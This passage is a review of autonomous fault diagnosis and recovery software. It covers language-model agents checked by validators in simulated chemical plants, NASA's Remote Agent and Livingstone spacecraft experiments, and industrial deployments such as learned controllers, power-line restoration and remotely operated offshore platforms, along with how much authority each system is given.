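m = (L − s) / (L − s₀)

The margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. The validator finds the smallest margin over the 30 minutes, with the plan and without it, and rejects the plan if it reduces that margin by more than 0.2. For example, pressure in the column is normally 1.0 bar, and the plant trips at 1.35 bar. If the pressure would rise to 1.14 bar without intervention, the margin is 0.6, so the validator rejects a plan that would take it above 1.21 bar. It also rejects any plan under which the plant would still cross a limit within the half hour, including one that only postpones a trip, which the digital twin might have applied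 to gain time.

### Results of the 500 runs

The first campaign tested only GPT-5 nano, which could make a new decision every five minutes while the fault lasted. The second, main campaign tested GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, all much weaker than the best models available when the study appeared. In this campaign, the models normally made one decision per fault, and another only after a new high-priority alarm or pump failure. Each model ran 20 scenarios in each of five configurations, for a total of 100 runs in the first campaign and 400 in the second. The table gives the number of plant stops out of 20, compared with 18 without the software.

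| Model | No validator | Judge | Digital twin | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Most of the benefit came from intervening at all. Even without a validator, the three stronger models prevented at least half of the stops, largely because starting the reserve pump solves a pump failure. Validators helped GPT-5 nano most when it could intervene every five minutes, perhaps because it then had more opportunities to do harm. But the two campaigns also differed in their diagnosis method and in the feedback after a rejection, so the frequency of intervention may not be the reason.

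None of the validators was best for every model. The rules gave the lowest count for GPT-5 nano and Llama but the highest for Qwen. With one run per case, a difference of one or two stops could easily be chance. Llama's drop from 13 to 7 is less likely to be chance, but it may have little to do with blocking bad plans. Without a validator, Llama did nothing in the four scenarios with a single pump failure, whereas with the rules it started the reserve pump within two and a half minutes. Having to fill in a structured justification may have led it to a usable command.

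The study also calculates that the three stronger models with a validator recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of a $399,000 loss in the second campaign. About 90 percent of that loss comes from an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop, so the dollar figures mostly repeat the results in the table.

Most configurations failed on the same seven scenarios, which largely explains why the number 7 appears so often. Three of the seven involve the leaking drum. Normally about 153 kmol of liquid enters the drum each hour, of which 80 return to the column and 73 leave as product. The leak drains another 100. If the inflow stays the same, the drum still loses 27 kmol an hour even when the level controller shuts off the product completely.

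In the first campaign, GPT-5 nano without a validator lowered the drum's set level. The controller responded by drawing off more product, and the plant stopped 13 minutes after the leak began instead of 36. With the digital twin, the software reduced production and raised the set temperature at the top of the column. The higher set temperature made the temperature controller send less liquid back, and the drum kept enough liquid until the leak ended. Each simulated fault ended at a scheduled time, at least ten minutes after the untreated plant would have tripped. A successful recovery in this test therefore means that the plant kept running until the fault ended, whereas a real leak would continue until someone repaired it.

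More information did not reliably correct such errors. In additional trials, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini sometimes proposed increasing the reflux while the drum was draining, although they had the relevant levels and a description of the control loops.

The other four difficult scenarios involve a loss of condenser cooling. For these, Vyas and Mercangöz simulated a range of permitted actions one at a time, and none kept the plant within its limits. A combination of actions might work. If none does, the right decision is to call for help or shut the plant down in an orderly way, and neither study rewards this. Alhazmi counted an orderly shutdown as a failure, and OperAItor's models had no command for one.

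### Deciding before the plant trips

In OperAItor, simulated time paused while the software computed each decision. The study recorded how long each decision took, which allows a rough estimate of what would have changed if the clock had kept running. The table gives average seconds per decision in the second campaign.

| Model | No validator | Judge | Digital twin | Rules | Rules and simulation |
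|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 8 | 20 | 118 | 28 | 99 |
| Qwen3 8B | 66 | 96 | 336 | 219 | 398 |
| Mistral 7B | 76 | 66 | 405 | 196 | 361 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 138 | 164 | 109 | 90 | 191 |

The fastest fault is a failure of the reflux pump, which stops the plant in 6.9 minutes. In a separate test, the monitor needed two minutes to confirm this fault. That leaves 4.9 minutes, or 294 seconds, for the decision and the remedy to take effect. Qwen and Mistral take longer than this on average with either validator that simulates the plant. They would probably have started the reserve pump too late, although the first table lists them as acting in time. GPT-5 nano with the digital twin would have had about three minutes to spare.

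A biased pressure sensor, by contrast, takes more than three hours to stop the plant, so even the slowest configuration would have enough time. Faster computers would also help, since Qwen, Mistral and Llama ran on local hardware. Alhazmi's simulation did keep running during decisions, with a fixed three-minute delay for each accepted action. In the example the study describes in detail, the plant would have tripped about three hours after the first pressure alarm without intervention.

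### Plant knowledge and a safe fallback

A language model's training covers pumps in general but rarely includes which pump bypasses which in a particular plant. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) supplied these details from a knowledge graph, a database of equipment, operating states and the permitted moves between those states. One language model used the graph to choose a state in which the plant could continue operating, and a second chose the commands. A simulation then tested the plan. The monitoring software had already identified the fault for the models, so the experiment tested only the choice of remedy.

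The first test plant was a simulated mixing rig with four tanks, a main pump and a bypass pump. GPT-4.1-mini handled all 60 faulty runs correctly, and the older GPT-4o-mini handled 51. GPT-4o-mini always included every device the plan required, but it added others. When the main pump was wearing out and the plan called for the bypass, it often switched on the main pump as well, apparently redoing a decision that the first model had already made.

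The second plant was a stirred reactor with a cooling jacket. When deposits on the jacket reduced the cooling, the cooling valve opened fully and the temperature kept rising. The valve could open no further, so the remedy was to feed in less material so that the reaction produced less heat. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs across three faults and GPT-4o-mini in 23. With a cooling valve stuck nearly shut, GPT-4o-mini failed in six of ten runs, and feedback never led it to an acceptable plan after the software rejected its first one.

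After too many rejected plans, control passed to a fixed fallback program. Vyas and colleagues counted these runs as failures even if the plant kept operating, because they wanted to measure the language model. The fallback may matter more to a plant owner, since it determines what happens when the model fails. An earlier design in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) gave control either to a cautious program or to a human operator. In the second case, the operator would receive a fault the software had already failed to solve, with less time left to solve it.

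Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, choose how to validate the language model's proposed remedy according to the type of decision. If the remedy is a choice among known operating states, checking it against the permitted moves takes almost no computation, so the model can try many times. If the remedy changes a temperature or flow, it must be simulated to find out whether the plant will reach the new value, so the model gets few attempts. They advise against using language models where a set of rules already covers the faults or where the plant must react in milliseconds. They expect the knowledge graph to take the most work in deployment, because people still have to check what software extracts from drawings and procedures.

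The tutorial also states that the language model never has authority to act, because each plan must pass the validator. This is true of the model alone, but if the validator is also software and no person approves the plan, the system as a whole decides and acts, which is delegated control.

### Faults that nobody thought to simulate

OperAItor's digital twin copies the simulated plant exactly, including the fault, so when the drum leaks, the twin's drum leaks at the same rate. In a real plant, someone would have to discover the leak before the twin could include it. A twin without the leak would show that lowering the set level is harmless, because its drum would settle at the new level of at least 16 kmol, safely above the 10.6 kmol at which the plant stops. The validator's strongest evidence against that plan therefore depended on the twin including the leak, which a real plant's twin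 might not do.

Alhazmi's simulation is more realistic in this respect, because its validator used a model of the healthy plant without the disturbance. In the longer failures, the validator approved actions that later contributed to a trip. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a digital twin can test a plan only against faults that someone has already modelled.

The scoring also gave no credit for reporting that a fault was unfamiliar. OperAItor's diagnosis module could choose only from a catalogue of known faults, and every fault in the test was in the catalogue. In Alhazmi's test the model could answer "unknown", but this always counted as wrong, so it scored no better than a confident wrong diagnosis. For an operator, "unknown" is much more useful than a wrong diagnosis, because it is a reason to check the equipment before doing anything.

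Faults are also far more frequent in simulated tests than in a real plant. All 20 OperAItor scenarios include at least one fault, so they cannot show how often the software would interfere with a healthy plant over a year. The needless interventions in Alhazmi's study suggest that such interference could be frequent. Neither study gave the same faults to human operators, so the results compare software only with regulatory control or other software, and do not show whether a trained crew would have saved more of the runs.

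## Spacecraft flights: model-based diagnosis given real authority

Operators cannot go to a spacecraft to check a valve, and they may be out of contact when it fails. A radio signal takes between three and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a fault that leaves 30 seconds to respond will have run its course before anyone on Earth learns of it. Even close to Earth, contact is intermittent. *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One* (Hayden, Sweet and colleagues) describes a NASA satellite in Earth orbit with ground contacts of about ten minutes and gaps of about three hours. Operators are also expensive. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues) describes conventional control as the work of a large, highly skilled team that writes out every activity in advance as a timed list of commands. For these reasons, spacecraft became the first serious trial of software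 that diagnoses a fault and acts on its own conclusion.

### Safe mode

Spacecraft usually protect themselves against faults without diagnosing them. When a reading crosses a critical limit, the spacecraft enters safe mode. It shuts down nonessential systems and waits for people to find the cause and send new commands. Newhouse, McDougal and colleagues write in *Results from the NASA Spacecraft Fault Management Workshop* that deep-space missions commonly split fault management between the spacecraft and the ground.

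*Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment* (Hayden, Sweet and Shulman) explains how this worked for the satellite's battery. If the charge stayed below 85 percent for three readings in a row, the main computer sent a warning. Below 70 percent, it ran a stored list of commands that switched off equipment and made the satellite safe. As a backup, if the battery voltage fell below 25.2 volts, the power electronics set the recorded charge to 50 percent, whatever its true value, to force the main computer to act.

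Engineers can write and inspect such rules easily, and operators can switch them off one at a time. One rule on Earth Observing One reacted when the satellite turned towards the sun with its instrument covers open. Operators disabled it for manoeuvres in the Earth's shadow, where the sun could do no damage. But like other limit checks, these rules reveal little about the cause of a fault. One power failure can set off many alarms, and a failed sensor looks the same as a failed component.

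Safe mode works without identifying the cause of a fault, because shutting down is the right response to most serious faults. But it takes time away from normal operations. *Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations with Autonomous Systems*, a 2020 paper on space observatories, puts the loss at 4 percent, or about 15 days a year.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA gave a program called Remote Agent control of Deep Space 1, a probe built to try out 12 new technologies. Operators sent it goals, such as taking navigation pictures every day and running the ion engine for up to 12 hours, and the software worked out the commands. It had three main parts:

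- The planner turned goals into a schedule. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, report that a plan contained 15 to 25 activities and took 50 to 90 minutes to compute, using a quarter of the probe's processor.
- The executive broke each activity down into commands, sent them and checked that they worked.
- Livingstone, the diagnosis program that Williams and Nayak had developed, inferred the state of 57 modelled components and recommended repairs.

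When something failed, the executive first tried another method or requested a repair from Livingstone. If the plan could not continue, the executive put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new plan. The onboard computer took about an hour to produce one, so the spacecraft did not have to wait for people.

The team could not count on a real fault during a short test, so it simulated four by feeding the software false readings. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a statement from the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, describes the results:

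| Simulated failure | What Remote Agent did |
|---|---|
| Camera stuck on | Made a new plan that allowed for the power the camera was using |
| Electronics unit not responding | Reset the unit |
| Sensor giving a false reading | Identified the sensor as faulty and the device it measured as healthy |
| Thruster stuck off | Switched to a different set of thrusters |

Either of two valves could have caused the thruster fault, but the same remedy worked for both. The four tests showed that the whole process, from sensor reading to command, could work on a real spacecraft. They were much weaker evidence that it could handle unexpected faults, because the team had chosen these failures in advance and rehearsed them on the ground.

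### What people kept

Control was delegated to the probe. It could not communicate with Earth while it turned its camera towards asteroids, so nobody could have vetoed a command.

The project still kept several ways to retake control. A single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's ordinary fault protection, disabled Remote Agent completely. The team also set Remote Agent to react to slightly smaller deviations than the ordinary protection did, so that it had the first chance to deal with a fault. If it took too long, the ordinary protection would shut it down and handle the fault. Nayak and colleagues say that this tight control helped persuade the project to allow the experiment.

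Managers restricted the tasks as well. Two months before the flight, they ruled out switching off the camera because of concerns about its temperature. They also limited thrust to about 12 hours to keep the probe on course for an asteroid encounter in July. During the flight, the Remote Agent team kept watch around the clock.

### Over 800 bugs, and one more

The most realistic test equipment was in such demand that the team could run only ten tests on it in four weeks. The team kept it mainly for normal operation and ran hundreds of fault scenarios on less realistic simulators, some of them seven times faster than real time. Testing on these simulators found over 800 bugs in six months, all of which the team fixed. Bernard and colleagues count only 580 formal problem reports over two years, probably because developers often fixed bugs without filing a report. Of these reports, 85 were for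 Livingstone and 233 for the planner.

As the flight approached, fixing a bug became riskier than leaving it alone, because there was no time to repeat all the tests on the changed program. A review board rejected six of the last ten proposed changes. The team designed the flight plan to avoid the known bugs where it could. It also calculated that for about 0.5 percent of possible starting times, the planner would fail to find a plan in time, and it prepared a procedure for that case.

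Remote Agent took control on the morning of Monday, May 17. It dealt with the stuck camera and started the ion engine. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, 20 hours into the flight, the team realised that Remote Agent had not switched the engine off as expected. The spacecraft was in no danger, but the plan had stopped.

The fault was in the executive, where two processes ran at the same time and exchanged signals. The programmers had left out the protection that would have kept them from interrupting each other at the wrong moment. In flight the wrong process got ahead, and each then waited for a signal from the other. JPL says the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this bug. If the bug had been equally likely in every run, the chance that it would first appear in flight, right after 3,000 clean runs, would have been less than one in 3,000. The timing was therefore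 probably different on the spacecraft than on the ground, so more runs on the same test equipment might not have found the bug either.

The team sent simple commands to get more information, then stopped the experiment with about 70 percent of its objectives met. By late afternoon the team had found the cause. JPL presents this as a success for Remote Agent, which it says "provided all the clues". But Livingstone's model covered the spacecraft's hardware, not the executive's code. In Bernard and colleagues' account, people diagnosed the fault from the messages Remote Agent had been sending to Earth.

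The team wrote a fix for the bug overnight, but the project's managers refused to install it without more testing. Instead, they accepted a new six-hour scenario that the team had designed and tested in about ten hours. They judged the bug unlikely to recur in so short a run, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did.

The new scenario ran on Friday and included the other three simulated failures. This time a message about the state of the ion engine was lost before it reached Remote Agent, and the team still did not know why when it wrote its report. Livingstone's estimate of the engine's state was wrong from then on. The error happened to be harmless, and the software met its remaining objectives. Resending such messages at intervals would have prevented the error, but the team had considered this unnecessary for an experiment.

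Remote Agent controlled the spacecraft for about 35 hours in total. Its development took four years and cost $8 million. Both problems in flight came from the software around the diagnosis program, and the program's model could not have represented either of them.

### Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One

NASA planned to fly an improved version, Livingstone 2, on two experimental space planes, the X-34 and X-37, but cancelled both programmes before they reached flight. In 2004, engineers uploaded Livingstone 2 to the Earth Observing One satellite instead, where it only monitored the spacecraft and diagnosed faults. The engineers left out the part that recommends repairs because the satellite had little spare equipment to switch to.

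The new version, Livingstone 2, could keep several explanations and revise them later. In one test, the engineers simulated a failure of the sensor that reports when a camera's cover is fully open, so that it reported "not fully open" after a command to open the cover. Livingstone 2 listed two explanations, a failed sensor and a cover stuck halfway. Later the satellite commanded the cover to close, and a second sensor reported that it was fully closed. A stuck cover could not have closed, so only the failed sensor remained on the list.

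Livingstone 2 passed 16 of its 17 tests, 15 of which simulated a fault. In the test it failed, a switch was supposed to turn on and then off. The "off" command came before the satellite had reported whether the switch had turned on. By the time a reading arrived, the switch was off, as expected, so the software detected no fault.

The software then ran for at least 143 days, while the satellite took about 15 sets of images a day. None of the parts in its model failed in that time, so both alarms it raised were false. In one case, the satellite was recording images and transmitting data at the same time, and Livingstone 2 received the resulting readings without the commands that explained them. In the other, an overloaded processor delayed the record of a command to switch on a motor's power, so Livingstone 2 received that record 0.3 seconds after a reading that showed the motor had power.

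The long run showed that the program was stable and rarely raised false alarms, but it did not show whether the program could find a real fault. A few of the satellite's components had already failed, but Hayden and colleagues had left them out of the model, along with the power and attitude control systems. Attitude control varies continuously, which did not suit Livingstone's coarse values.

### Why no mission adopted it

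James Kurien and María Dolores R-Moreno helped fly both versions of Livingstone. In *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft* (2010), they report that no spacecraft project later used it in operations or flew another experiment with it, and that they knew of no project that had adopted any other form of model-based diagnosis. *Costs and Benefits of Model-based Diagnosis* (2008), an earlier version of the analysis, describes the case as an example of how honest expectations about a technology can differ from its effect on the customer's problems.

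Their method takes a mission that has already flown and estimates the most that a perfect diagnosis and recovery system could have been worth to it. If this maximum is low, no improvement in the software can justify the investment. They then identify the events that must all happen before a real system provides any benefit, and use these to estimate its expected value.

A rough calculation suggests that onboard diagnosis might save an observatory only a few days a year. Suppose the observatory loses 15 days a year to safe modes, the most that even a perfect system could save. If a real system's model covers half of the faults, half of those have a remedy on board, and the diagnosis is right 90 percent of the time, the saving falls to 15 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 3.4 days. Earth Observing One had two false alarms in 143 days, a rate of about five a year. If each one stopped work for a day,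 the system would lose more time than it saved. Engineers could probably have prevented those two alarms, but the saving would be small even without them.

Kurien and R-Moreno applied the method to the Mars Exploration Rovers, which landed in 2004. This led them to conclude that specific assumptions behind their expectations had been wrong.

Other work suggests that onboard diagnosis is difficult on rovers and sometimes saves little time. *Anomaly Recovery and the Mars Exploration Rovers* explains that the operations team expected the rovers to run into unforeseen terrain, and responded by planning a different drive for the next day. Onboard software could have saved about a day at most for such problems. Terrain can also produce the same symptoms as a broken part. A wheel may draw more current because its motor is failing or because the ground is soft. Dearden and Clancy, two NASA researchers,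 considered traditional model-based diagnosis unsuitable for rovers, partly because rovers' readings depend so much on the surroundings.

The best reply comes from astronomy, where *Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations with Autonomous Systems* estimates from records of past safe modes that onboard planning and diagnosis might avert about half of the anomalies that cause them. This would give each space observatory an extra week of work a year, or 11 weeks across NASA's fleet. The estimate is based on a loss of 4 percent of working time, which is a lower bound because some anomalies interrupt work without triggering safe mode. An extra week is valuable on a telescope that many astronomers compete to use, and missions could share the cost of the software. But each spacecraft would still need its own model and tests, and no flight has confirmed the estimate.

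### Since 2010

Mission staff worried most about Remote Agent's onboard planner, yet onboard planning has since had more practical use than onboard diagnosis. NASA's Perseverance rover now schedules some of its own activities on Mars, which saves energy for driving and collecting samples. Research on model-based diagnosis for spacecraft has continued, but mostly on the ground.

*Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures*, a 2019 study, looked at software that runs small tests to tell possible faults apart. The researchers stored the tests as scripts that spacecraft can already run. They found that the scripts could outgrow the onboard memory as the number of instruments increased, and that the modelling could be tedious. Nobody had yet shown that the scripts would run fast enough. More recently, Gomez, Hasnain and colleagues, in *Scalable Model-Based Discrete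 Mode Estimation for a Lunar Rover Power System*, combined physical equations with probabilities to track the state of a rover's power supply. Their team included Brian Williams, who helped to create Livingstone. Their framework handles the kind of changing, uncertain conditions that Livingstone's coarse values handled badly, but they developed it for a simplified system.

Lack of trust is another obstacle. In a summary of its work on testing such software, JPL (2019) points out that if engineers are not confident in a diagnosis, operators will often have to review any decision based on it. The spacecraft must then wait for people again, so the diagnosis saves little time.

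*Space AI* (2025), a review, recommends that onboard software handle frequent, well-understood faults and pass complex or ambiguous ones to the ground with more information. This division of work is cautious, but it makes little use of the main advantage of model-based diagnosis over simple rules, which is locating faults that nobody has listed. Those faults would mostly go to people, who would use the model for advice.

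## Industrial use: what plants have delegated and what remains advice

Factories and power networks can spread the cost of supervisory software over years of continuous operation, and they can usually send someone to check a doubtful diagnosis. Several now let software act by itself. In process plants, however, it does so mostly during normal operation, and software that deals with abnormal events usually just advises operators.

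| Case | What the software does | Who decides | Fallback | Who reports the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room assistant at refineries | Forecasts alarms and advises | Operator | Ordinary alarms | Vendor and customers |
| Distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan | Adjusts valves | Software | Operators switch it off | Vendor and customer |
| Gas treatment at Fadhili, Saudi Arabia | Adjusts the process to save energy and chemicals | Software | Existing safety functions | Vendor and customer |
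| Faults on power lines | Locates and isolates the fault, restores supply | Software or operator, depending on the mode | Operator reviews the plan | Utilities, through the US government |
| Yggdrasil oil and gas field, Norway | Carries out start-up and well sequences | Operator | Independent shutdown systems | Owner and regulator, before production starts |

### Forecasting alarms

Honeywell, which supplies control systems to refineries and chemical plants, sells a program called Experion Operations Assistant. It uses language models to analyse a plant's past data and current readings, and warns operators of developing problems. Honeywell (2026) launched it in March after pilots with several companies, including Chevron and TotalEnergies. In the pilots, it predicted problems an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm would have sounded. The program also gives advice, but Honeywell does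 not report how often it identifies the cause of a problem.

The pilot at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, shows how little evidence is public. Honeywell (2025) reported that on one unit, which turns heavy oil residue into lighter products, the software forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes ahead. The average would be the same if four warnings came five minutes ahead and one came 40 minutes ahead. Honeywell did not report how many events the software missed or how many of its warnings were false. Suppose the pilot lasted three months. With one false warning per 12-hour shift, only 5 of 185 warnings would have been correct, or less than 3 percent. With one false warning a month, 5 of 8 would have been correct. Both cases fit the published result, but operators would soon ignore the first program and might come to rely on the second.

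The software's success is also hard to measure once operators respond to its warnings. If they act and no alarm follows, they may have prevented it, or the warning may have been false. A plant could test the software by first running it without showing anyone its forecasts, or by comparing similar units with and without it. Honeywell reports neither test.

A few extra minutes help most when the operator already knows what to do. In Ohio, finding the source of the naphtha took most of an hour, so ten minutes' warning would have been too little unless the software had also helped operators find it.

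In June, Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, which makes "recommendations and automated decisions" and can act on the operator's behalf to resolve anomalies. This would delegate control of abnormal situations to the software, a much larger step than forecasting an alarm. Honeywell does not specify which actions the software may take alone or whether operators can veto them, so Experion Cognition could belong at level 6, 7 or higher on Sheridan's scale.

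Honeywell demonstrated the product at a working petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. In January the owner, Borouge, said the results "indicate the potential" to increase efficiency by up to 20 percent, reduce downtime by 20 percent and lower operating costs by up to 15 percent. These figures are projections, not measured results. Honeywell planned to start selling the product in the third quarter of 2026, while Borouge still planned to run more demonstrations and consider extending it to other plants.

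### Learned controllers in Japan and Saudi Arabia

The distillation column in Yokkaichi has run under delegated control for more than four years. It purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had failed to balance these aims as the weather and the feed changed. The fullest account is *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by the control-system vendor Yokogawa. It reports a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials.

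Yokogawa's controller uses reinforcement learning. During training, a program tries out actions, receives a score for the results and gradually finds the rule that earns the highest total score. This rule is called a policy, a = π(s), where s stands for the current readings and a for the valve settings. Model-based control works differently. It uses an explicit system model to calculate the future readings ŷ that a series of valve settings u would produce, and chooses the series with the lowest cost, for example

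Σ (ŷ − target)² + w Σ (change in u)²

where w discourages large valve movements. The learned policy goes straight from readings to valve settings and does not produce ŷ. Supervisory software therefore gets no prediction from it to compare with the measurements, and so no residual. The policy may even hide a fault by compensating for it, as the level controller did in the example tank.

Training still required a model, so Yokogawa (2022) built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the controller on it. Engineers then checked the controller against live readings and past operating data, including data from periods when problems had occurred. They also asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions.

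For the next six months, the controller only gave advice, and operators entered the settings they accepted by hand. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, they had up to 17,500 chances to catch a bad recommendation before the controller got direct access to the valves. Fixed rules limit what the controller can do. The plant's alarms remain active, as do its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. Operators can switch the controller off and return to conventional control.

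In early 2022, the controller ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Over the following year, through seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C, the column used about 40 percent less steam than under manual control. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the same control model remained usable after modifications to the plant, and Sakura says it has caused no problems since.

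This is good evidence that software can take over a tedious routine task, even though it comes from the vendor and its customer. It is much weaker evidence about faults. A fault that happens once in ten years on average has only about a one in three chance of occurring at all in four years. ENEOS also chose a column that suited the method. Sakura says the company did not want to replace conventional control where it already worked well.

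The Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia uses the same learning method on a larger process. Its acid gas removal unit uses a chemical called amine to strip hydrogen sulfide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, and steam to clean the amine for reuse. Yokogawa and the plant's owner, Aramco, installed several learned controllers that work together (Yokogawa, 2025). They trained the controllers on a simulator, evaluated their reliability, and then introduced them in three phases, each covering more of the unit, until the software controlled the core process. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, the plant's safety and interlock functions "remained fully intact", although neither Yokogawa nor the article lists them.

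The first results were reductions of 10 to 15 percent in amine and steam use and about 5 percent in power use. Yokogawa also reports far fewer manual interventions but gives no count, and it does not describe what it compared the savings with. A detailed evaluation was still under way when it announced these figures in October 2025. A later Control Global article, *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power*, repeats the initial figures.

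The controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili optimise normal operation but do not diagnose faults, so an operator who no longer adjusts valves every 15 minutes still has to find the cause when something breaks. Yokogawa is more cautious with generative AI, which includes language models. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a solutions architect at the company, says in the later Control Global article that the technology can produce recommendations, "though not yet for closed-loop control".

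The learning method does not determine how much authority the software has. At a craft brewery in Kyoto, the algorithm used in the Fadhili controllers only proposed a temperature schedule, which the brewmaster reviewed and set by hand. Fermentation took 240 hours instead of 336.

### Power lines that restore themselves

Electricity companies have gone further than process plants in delegating the response to faults. Their software performs fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR). It contains an explicit system model, essentially a map of how the lines and switches connect.

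Suppose a power line supplies four sections in a row with 500 customers each, and a remotely controlled switch separates each section from the next. When a tree falls on the third section, the circuit breaker at the substation opens and all 2,000 customers lose power. Sensors recorded a surge of current through the first two switches but not the third, so the fault must be in the third section. The software opens the switches on either side of that section, closes the breaker to restore the first two sections, and connects the fourth to a neighbouring line. Only the 500 customers in the third section have to wait for the repair crew.

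Handling power-line faults suits delegated control. The software only has to locate the fault, because the remedy is the same whether a tree or a broken insulator caused it. The number of possible locations is small, and operators can reverse most switching actions. A chemical plant has many more kinds of fault, and a wrong action there can ruin a batch or release something dangerous.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) covers 266 such operations at five utilities between April 2013 and March 2014. In the best results, the systems reduced the number of customers who lost power by 45 percent and the total minutes customers spent without power by 51 percent. The data came from the utilities themselves, and the department had helped pay for the equipment. Still, these figures measure what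 happened in a defined set of real faults, which none of the refinery or gas plant figures do.

In the system that Oracle (2021) documents, a setting determines how much the software can do without an operator. In manual mode, it carries out switching only after an operator has reviewed the plan. In automatic mode, it switches by itself unless it detects that the plan would overload equipment, in which case it stops and waits for an operator. This prevents some dangerous actions, but it also leaves operators with the harder cases, when customers are already without power.

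Utilities can also delegate one step at a time. DISTRIBUTECH's *Pioneering ADMS-FLISR Validation*, a 2026 conference presentation, describes a utility that first checked how accurately its software located faults. The utility then let the software locate faults automatically and advise on how to isolate them, and planned to add advice on restoring power later. Twelve years after the federal report, the team was still comparing the software's locations with actual faults in the field and investigating the cause when the accuracy was unacceptable.

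### Yggdrasil: fewer people on site

At Yggdrasil, a group of oil and gas fields off Norway, the owner, Aker BP, is building three platforms that operators will control from Stavanger, on the mainland. Two will normally have nobody on board. The third, Hugin A, will have a crew for the first few years, but Aker BP hopes eventually to leave it empty for four weeks out of six. In July 2026, Offshore's *Aker BP switches on power from shore for North Sea Yggdrasil project* reported that production was due to start in 2027, so there are no operating results yet.

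Aker BP had already moved control of the staffed Ivar Aasen platform to land. When the regulator approved that plan, only four of the about 70 people working on the platform were control-room operators, according to AOG Digital's *Offshore Platforms Controlled from Land*. Moving the control room therefore did little by itself to reduce the number of people at sea. Yggdrasil removes the field crew as well. This would protect workers like the two who died in Ohio, but operators would have nobody nearby to check a gauge when they doubted its reading.

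Humans can still make the decisions in remote operation. Aker BP's *Demonstrated the Future of Oil and Gas Operations* calls a high degree of autonomy a long-term ambition. From the first day, AI agents will work only on maintenance and planning. Gerhard Koch, a vice president at Siemens Energy, which supplies Yggdrasil's control systems, writes in POWER that human operators should "retain final authority" in industrial AI.

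Aker BP has automated the execution of procedures. Operators will start prepared sequences that carry out many steps, such as opening a well or starting up part of the plant. The Norwegian offshore safety regulator, Havtil (2026), audited the project in May and found four breaches of the regulations, one of which concerned these sequences. In its full report, Havtil (2026) counts about 1,800 of them, mostly for wells. Aker BP had tested individual sequences in a simulator, which the regulator considered useful for finding errors early. But the company had set no formal criteria for developing, testing and using the sequences, and had not tested how operators would cope with several at once. Most of the roughly 1.6 million possible pairs of sequences would never run together, but someone has to work out which ones might.

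Two operators will eventually monitor and run the whole area and handle any faults and accidents. Aker BP's own 2025 workload analysis found that this could be mentally demanding and give operators conflicting tasks. It identified high workload as a risk even assuming that all the new digital tools would work as planned. A 2024 analysis of the control room hardly covered those tools and called for a follow-up, which the company planned to carry out only once the platforms were running.

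The protective systems are more conventional. Aker BP told the regulator that its process shutdown functions do not rely on the process control system or the subsea sensors and are kept separate from the emergency shutdown system. A fault in a start-up sequence should therefore not disable the equipment that stops the plant. However, the regulator warned that losing power or communications could directly affect operators' ability to monitor the platforms and bring them to a safe state.

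Havtil neither sells nor uses the software, so its audit is the most independent evidence in any of these cases. It is also the only source that describes shortcomings in detail. Vendors and their customers rarely announce abandoned pilots or controllers that operators switched off, so the successes they report are not enough to estimate how often such projects fail.

### Why plants hold back

A plant saves money from optimisation every day, but from diagnosis only when something would otherwise break down. Suppose a plant spends $2 million a year on steam. A controller that cuts this by 10 percent saves $200,000, which shows up in the monthly bills. A diagnostic program that prevents two stops a year at $20,000 each saves $40,000, but nobody can prove that the stops would have happened without it. A program that prevents an explosion would be worth far more, but a plant may run for decades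 without finding out whether its program would prevent one.

Engineers also have to update an explicit system model as the plant changes. Suppose the model covers 2,000 valves, pumps, instruments and pipes, and 5 percent of them change each year. If correcting and testing each entry takes a day, updating the model takes 100 days a year, nearly half of one engineer's working time. A large refinery can spare an engineer for this work, but it also has to make sure the engineer learns of every change, because software with an outdated model may diagnose a fault in a healthy part. On a power network, it may isolate the wrong section.

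Yokogawa reported in 2022 that conventional model-based control works poorly when machinery changes or the composition of materials changes significantly. Yokogawa sells the alternative, but its explanation is consistent with the general difficulty of keeping models up to date. Learned controllers reduce this work only if they tolerate such changes, as the one at Yokkaichi did after one round of modifications. A larger change might require a new simulator and more training.

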